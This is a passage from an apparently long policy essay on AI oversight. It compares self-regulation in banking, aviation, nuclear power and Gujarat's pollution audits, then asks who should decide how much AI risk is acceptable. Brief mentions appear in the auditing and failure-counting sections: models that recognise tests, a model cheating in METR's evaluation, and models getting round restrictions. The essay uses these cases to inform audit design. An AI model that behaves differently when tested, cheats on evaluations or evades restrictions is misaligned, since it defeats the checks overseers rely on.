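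Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated, which suggests that they knew those loans were risky. The estimates were lowest at banks short of capital, which therefore had the most to gain. The largest errors were in loans that banks made after the reform, and the researchers found no sign that banks simply cut an estimate once it began to count. They don't accuse the banks of fraud, and they compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

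Amodei's plan could create the same problem, because a model's score on a capability test would determine whether its developer had to wait or add safeguards. A regulator could use the researchers' method and compare that score with figures the company produces for other purposes. If a developer tells customers that its new model is excellent at finding software flaws but tells the regulator that it is mediocre at breaking into networks, the regulator should ask the developer to explain the difference.

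### Boeing employees acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it lets manufacturers' employees do part of the work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily replace them. They also depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and promotions.

In October 2018 and March 2019 two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Most pilots didn't know the software existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had allowed MCAS to act on a single sensor and had not classified the software as critical to safety, a classification that would have led the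 FAA to examine it more closely.

In 2016 one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly, but he did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not report the test, and no rule required it to.

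The FAA's own staff were not much better protected from pressure. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43 per cent of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died," said Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, according to Good Morning America.

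Democratic staff wrote the report, which covers only one aircraft and so can't show that delegation usually fails. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer. Congress kept delegation but passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees may act on its behalf.

The case also counts against the view that market forces will keep AI safe. Boeing had an enormous financial interest in avoiding a crash, and the disaster cost it more than $20 billion. But it was also racing to compete with a new Airbus, and the committee found that the resulting pressure on costs and schedules had put passengers at risk. The internal safety teams that the Accord requires would be in a similar position to Boeing's employees, since they would work for a company racing its competitors and report to its board.

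### Nuclear operators inspected each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using a team that includes experts on loan from other operators, and rates it. The companies' chief executives hear the ratings at a private meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing.

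Joseph Rees, who published a detailed study of INPO in 1994, thought it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Peer pressure alone can't explain this, because the chemical association also relied on embarrassing its members in front of each other. The nuclear companies had stronger reasons to act on their peers' criticism.

Another serious accident might have led the government to close every plant, including the well-run ones. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the law also requires the operators of all other American reactors to help pay, and each reactor's share can now exceed $150 million. Operators also insured their property through a company they owned jointly, which considered INPO's ratings when it set premiums.

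INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut down a reactor. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Executives who ignored INPO knew that they might have to deal with the NRC next.

This case went well, but its evidence is among the weakest of the five. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which probably explains some of the improvement. INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had visited for years without noticing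 the corrosion.

### Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors

The best evidence about outside auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because an auditor needed a licence, could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the licence for a false report.

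The audits were nevertheless poor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors had evidently not taken them all. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system, while the others hired their auditors as before.

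Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers'.

The researchers also sent engineers to take readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the engineers found 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

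| All pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor | The plant | The researchers, from a central fund |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29 in 100 | About 5 in 100 |
| Plants' actual emissions six months later | No change in the rules to respond to | Lower by 0.21 standard deviations |

The fall in emissions was modest compared with the differences between plants, but it was largest at the dirtiest ones. An honest report was riskiest for those plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

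Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the system mattered more than the auditors' characters. The experiment can't show which change helped most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them all together. They think the changes depended on each other. For example, without surprise visits, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings.

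### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Penalties | Who checked | Who bore the losses | Could outsiders measure results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Expulsion, never used | Each company | Mostly each company, though all shared the bad reputation | Yes, from emissions |
| German banks | Supervisor could reject a model | Bank, then supervisor | Banks, and taxpayers in a crisis | Yes, but only after loans defaulted |
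| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA could refuse to certify | Partly Boeing's own staff | Passengers and Boeing | Not before the crashes |
| Nuclear operators | NRC could close a plant | Other operators and the NRC | All operators | Partly, from minor failures |
| Gujarat's new system | Regulator could cut off power | Assigned auditors and surprise visitors | Plants and their neighbours | Yes, from emissions |

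In both successes, a regulator could shut the business down, and people the business had not chosen did the checking. But the power to penalize companies is not enough, since the supervisors in Germany and the FAA had strong powers too. They relied on information from the companies they supervised and didn't discover in time that it was misleading. Shared losses helped the nuclear operators, but Gujarat succeeded without them. Five cases are too few to prove any of this, but they give AI policymakers something to check for.

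### Penalties and outside checks in AI

American frontier developers face much weaker penalties than the nuclear operators did. The Accord carries no penalties, and California's law mainly enforces promises that developers wrote themselves. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is closer to the NRC's power. The order that made Anthropic suspend its newest models in June was also closer, though US officials improvised it.

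Outside checks on AI companies are roughly like those on Gujarat's factories before the experiment. Developers choose and pay their own auditors under both the Accord and the Illinois law. California will have a register of licensed auditors, but Gujarat had one too. METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates, but it can evaluate them only if they invite it.

A public agency could copy most of the Gujarat system. It could assign auditors, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and repeat a random fifth of their tests. If testing every new model cost $30 million a year, as in the earlier example, repeating a fifth of the tests would cost $6 million, not counting computing power. CAISI could pay the $6 million from its current budget.

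Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model. If there are only three, a developer can try to stay on good terms with all of them. But it still couldn't dismiss one for a bad report. The power to do that was probably the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat.

A more serious difference is that surprise inspections may not work as well on AI models as on factories. Duflo and colleagues note that plants could run their filters harder on the day of a scheduled audit; an unannounced visit solves that problem. But AI models can sometimes tell from the task itself that they are being tested, even when the test is unannounced. Auditors could instead check records of how a model behaves with real customers, though this works only for models already in use.

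### Sharing the losses from an accident

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. After the attack on Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents, federal investigators sent demands to Anthropic as well. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that when a failure hurts the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave preventing it to others. The chemical association could protect its industry's shared reputation either by reducing the danger or by persuading the public that the danger was small, and AI companies have the same two options.

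Companies would find it harder to talk their way out of a shared bill for accidents. Suppose Congress made each of six developers pay up to $2 billion towards the damage from any accident that one of them caused. If one developer's model did $20 billion of damage, the other five would together owe $10 billion, so they would have good reason to find out whether their rivals were being careless. The rule would have to make the developer that caused the accident pay much more than the others, or each developer would have less reason to be careful itself.

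Electricity companies could inspect each other fairly comfortably because most had local monopolies and didn't compete for customers. AI developers compete, so an engineer inspecting a rival could learn things worth billions of dollars. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step toward mutual inspection by testing each other's released models, but neither let the other inspect its training. Sharing losses might therefore work better for AI if the companies jointly paid independent inspectors.

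Foreign developers also complicate the comparison. An American law could not easily make a Chinese developer contribute to the fund. American developers couldn't inspect that company either, but they would suffer from a public backlash if its model caused a disaster.

### Counting failures that rarely happen

The researchers could show that German banks were too optimistic because a few borrowers in every hundred default each year. Nobody can check a claim about AI catastrophes in this way. If a developer says that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, ten years without one would do little to support the claim, because even if the true chance were one in twenty, there would be a 60 per cent chance of getting through those years safely. The record could prove the developer wrong only after a catastrophe had happened.

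Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for inspectors to compare plants by, but reactors shut themselves down unexpectedly often enough that counting those shutdowns gives a partial measure of safety. The equivalent for AI might be how often a model gets round a restriction or reaches a computer system it wasn't supposed to. Companies already investigate such events, but they don't all count them the same way, and a company that looks harder will find more.

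Outsiders would also need to see the figures. King and Lenox doubted that anyone could have done their study in most other industries, because few have to publish so much data. California's incident reports are confidential, so nobody could now do a similar study of whether developers who signed the Accord have fewer incidents than those who didn't.

Even good figures can go out of date. A German bank needed three years of experience with a risk model before supervisors would approve it, while a frontier AI developer may replace its best model within months. A record of how often last year's model broke out of its restrictions is some evidence of how careful the developer is, but weaker evidence of what the next model can do.

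Better auditing would still leave American AI developers mostly choosing their own limits, as the chemical companies did. In Gujarat, by contrast, the law had already set a limit for each pollutant, such as 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre of air, so the auditors only had to report whether a plant exceeded it. The NRC also sets minimum requirements that every reactor must meet, regardless of INPO's views.

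## Who is entitled to decide how much risk is acceptable

American law sets no limit for most of what a frontier model might do, so a developer's chief executive often has to choose one. If she were honest, understood her models perfectly and cared nothing for money, most reasons to distrust her advice would disappear. But other people would still bear the harm she had decided to accept, and they never gave her the right to make that decision for them.

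The philosopher David Estlund raised this objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others what society should do, but denies that this knowledge gives them authority. A doctor may be right that her neighbour should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to take away his cigarettes.

### Altman's bargain

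In an interview that Politico ran on 4 October 2026, Sam Altman said he believes "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for "people having the agency".

Altman was contrasting OpenAI with Anthropic, and saw "a lot of daylight" between them on regulation, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Warrant Accepting Some Risks*. He said some people would let a single lab in San Francisco keep the technology and hand out its benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic replied that its proposed rules would apply only to frontier models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. Amodei's plan doesn't give one lab control of the technology.

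Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, quotes Altman as saying that he wouldn't accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI. But he would turn down a guarantee of no major hacks and "zero scams", because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with AI. He said some bad things will happen "as society figures out the resilience".

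Accepting some risk is often reasonable. Preventing every scam would require banning email, and Americans put up with nearly 40,000 road deaths in 2024 because they value driving. But elected legislators set most traffic rules, and voters can press them for changes.

Altman's bargain also depends on judgements that no test of a model could confirm. The benefits could be a thousand times larger than the harm and still go to people other than those harmed. He predicts a boom in small businesses, according to TechRadar, but that won't repay a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI scam. Society may well learn resilience from such cases, but only after the early victims have been harmed. His exception for catastrophes also requires a judgement, because nobody can reduce the chance of one to zero. Someone has to decide whether one in a thousand is small enough.

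The argument that people should be free to make their own choices is strongest for risks they take themselves. An adult can choose to follow a chatbot's investment advice, but if an AI agent disables a hospital's network, a patient there may never have used the model.

### One probability, two release rules

Suppose a new model would save 100 lives by helping hospitals diagnose patients. Everyone agrees that there is also a 1 per cent chance that criminals will use it in an attack that kills 5,000 people, an average of 50 deaths.

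Maria counts every life equally. Since 100 is more than 50, she would release the model. Her general rule is to release it if the chance of an attack is below 2 per cent, because 2 per cent of 5,000 is 100.

David thinks it is worse to expose people to a deadly danger they never agreed to than to fail to save the same number of patients. He counts each death from an attack as three, which makes the expected loss 150, so he would hold the model back. He would release it only if the chance of an attack were below about 0.67 per cent.

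Neither of them has made a mistake about the model or the arithmetic, and both rules follow from values that thoughtful people hold. More testing might change the 1 per cent, but it can't show whether David should change his three to a one, and the developer's engineers know no more about that than a nurse does.

The answer may also depend on who gains and who loses. If the same million people received the benefits and faced the risk of attack, the benefits would lower each person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 and the risk of attack would raise it by 1 in 20,000. Most people would probably accept that, and David might drop his extra weighting. He would have more reason to keep it if the benefits went to rich countries while an attack would probably hit countries whose hospitals can't afford good security.

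### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't completely avoid judging how much risk is acceptable, even if they try to report only the facts. Evidence never proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we want far better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

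A tester faces the same choice when setting a pass mark. Suppose the law caps a model's true rate of successful break-ins at 2 per cent, and the tester makes 100 attempts.

| Pass mark | Chance that a model with a true rate of 5% passes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% fails |
|---|---|---|
| At most two successes | 12% | 8% |
| At most one success | 4% | 26% |
| No successes | 0.6% | 63% |

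The dangerous model almost never passes under the strictest pass mark, but the acceptable one also fails nearly two-thirds of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors but not eliminate them. The tester can't use statistics to decide whether it is worse to release a model with a bad filter or delay one with a good filter, so a developer that calls its model safe after such a test has already made that judgement.

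Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should just report probabilities and let other people decide what to accept. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that this is hard to do because scientists also make such decisions earlier, when they select methods and describe their data. One of her examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist who counts a borderline slide as cancer risks causing needless regulation but is less likely to miss a danger.

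METR had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR published the different figures, so readers could see how much that choice mattered.

This doesn't let scientists report whatever they like, because wanting a number to be low is never evidence that it is. But it does mean that a legislature can't just supply the values and leave everything else to experts. It could instead set in advance how often it will tolerate each kind of error. For example, if it allowed a model with a true rate of 5 per cent no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing, a tester who made 100 attempts could pass the model only if at most one succeeded.

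### Should voters decide?

When reasonable people disagree as Maria and David do, somebody's values have to prevail. Voting gives each of them the same weight, and whoever loses can try again at the next election. If a chief executive decides, only her values count. Voters are entitled to a say because they have to live with the result, whether or not they are wise. In practice they would exercise that right through legislators and the agencies those legislators create, under one of the legal models that Europe and the states have begun to try.

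Many voters know very little about AI, though. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that ignorant voters impose unjustified risks on everyone else, and that better-informed citizens might deserve more power. This worry is serious when a decision depends on facts, since a voter who thinks that AI can't write software will underestimate the chance of a cyberattack. But David's weighting isn't an error that he could discover through study. A better objection to majority rule is that a majority may be so cautious that it harms a minority, for example by refusing a small risk when only people with a rare disease would benefit.

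Elected officials also have interests of their own, including campaign money from the AI industry, but voters can remove them. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Altman said of the rules for how ChatGPT behaves, "The person you should hold accountable is me." The public has no way to hold him accountable, and when OpenAI's board dismissed him, he was back within days.

National elections are a poor way to decide how much risk is acceptable when the harms cross borders. If Congress chose Maria's rule, the rule would put patients in Nairobi at risk, who can't vote for Congress. If bearing a risk gives people a claim to a say, Congress has only part of the authority it needs. The developer has even less, because governments can at least negotiate with each other on their citizens' behalf.

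Executives can fairly reply that someone has to decide until lawmakers act. Altman expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after he testified in 2023, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), but it still hasn't. Fortune reports that OpenAI consults philosophers and ethicists about ChatGPT's behaviour, but that Altman and the board have the final say. He aims for a "weighted average of humanity's moral view", which leaves OpenAI to choose the weights. Anthropic also chose for itself how long to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Neither company can avoid such decisions, since holding a model back also has drawbacks for other people.

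But the lack of a law doesn't mean the people at risk have agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times column on AI regulation, doctors had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the mid-19th century, but federal rules on coal dust came only in 1969. For most of that time mine owners largely decided how much dust their workers breathed, and few people would now say the owners were entitled to.

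Altman similarly fears that a handful of companies will end up controlling AI, and said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He also criticises people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", TechRadar reports. He has as much right as any other citizen to argue for liberty. But if OpenAI releases a model based on that argument, people who disagree with him also face the risk.

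### What Americans have told pollsters

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Asked which was more important, 73 per cent chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent chose the United States staying ahead of other countries. More respondents said slowing AI development would be a good thing (55 per cent) than a bad thing (13 per cent). Most also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

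The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent of Americans "worry" that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the same figure as the share who "believe" it. Both articles paraphrase the poll question, and the difference matters because people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

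Americans don't have much faith in their current officials either, but many voters apparently still want the government to set rules. In a second Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October, 57 per cent of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress. But 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted stricter government regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

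These polls are good evidence that the public has not already accepted the companies' judgement. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't show otherwise, because people who use a product accept its risks only for themselves. But the right to decide comes from a procedure such as an election or a law, not from a poll, so a company with a 70 per cent approval rating would have no more authority over a hospital's patients than one with 30 per cent.

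Polls are also too imprecise to set a limit on risk. Hardly anyone opposes developing AI "responsibly", and the 55 per cent who favour a slowdown may mean anything from 60 days to ten years. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, which is compatible with nearly every proposal now before Congress.

Answers to questions about deaths are especially sensitive to wording. In a 1981 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Of the students told that one option would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. Only 22 per cent of another group chose the same option when told that 400 people would die under it. A pollster could probably get a majority for either Maria's rule or David's by changing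 the wording.

### Asking people who have heard the evidence

A citizens' assembly tries to solve this problem by giving ordinary people time to think. Organisers choose members at random, usually adjusting for age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and from people on each side, discuss what they have heard and vote on recommendations. Ireland held one on abortion, with 99 citizens and a judge as chair. In 2017 nearly two-thirds of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason. The assembly made the question easier for politicians to take on, and the following year the government left the decision to voters in a referendum, where 66 per cent chose to remove the constitutional ban.

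Public consultations are cheaper, but because anyone can take part, they mostly attract people with time, money or strong opinions. They also have little effect if they come after the decision. That could happen with the Super Intelligence Force's consultations, since the six companies' standards are due before its report. The Accord gives the public no role. According to the Los Angeles Times, the AI analyst Gary Marcus wrote that its signatories had in effect agreed "not to give the public a voice".

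AI companies have themselves tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the results into principles, about half of which overlapped with its own, and trained an experimental model on them. In March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules it used to train Claude 3.

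So the public did change a real product, though only slightly. Anthropic chose the subject, merged similar statements and decided which result to adopt. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should release a model, or how much danger to other people would be acceptable. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about its rules for model behaviour in 2025 and also made some changes, with the same limitations.

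A public body would need to sponsor an assembly on acceptable risk and ask it a harder question. Its members could hear from developers, hospital managers and patients who might benefit from a new model, then choose between rules like Maria's and David's. Congress or a state legislature would make the final decision and would have to explain publicly any departure from the assembly's recommendation. The organisers would have a lot of influence because they would choose the witnesses, and many of the people who know the models best would still come from the companies.

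An assembly could decide once how many deaths would justify a delay, and testers could apply its answer to each new model. The assembly might take six months, and developers would release newer models in that time, but people's views on this question don't change with every release.
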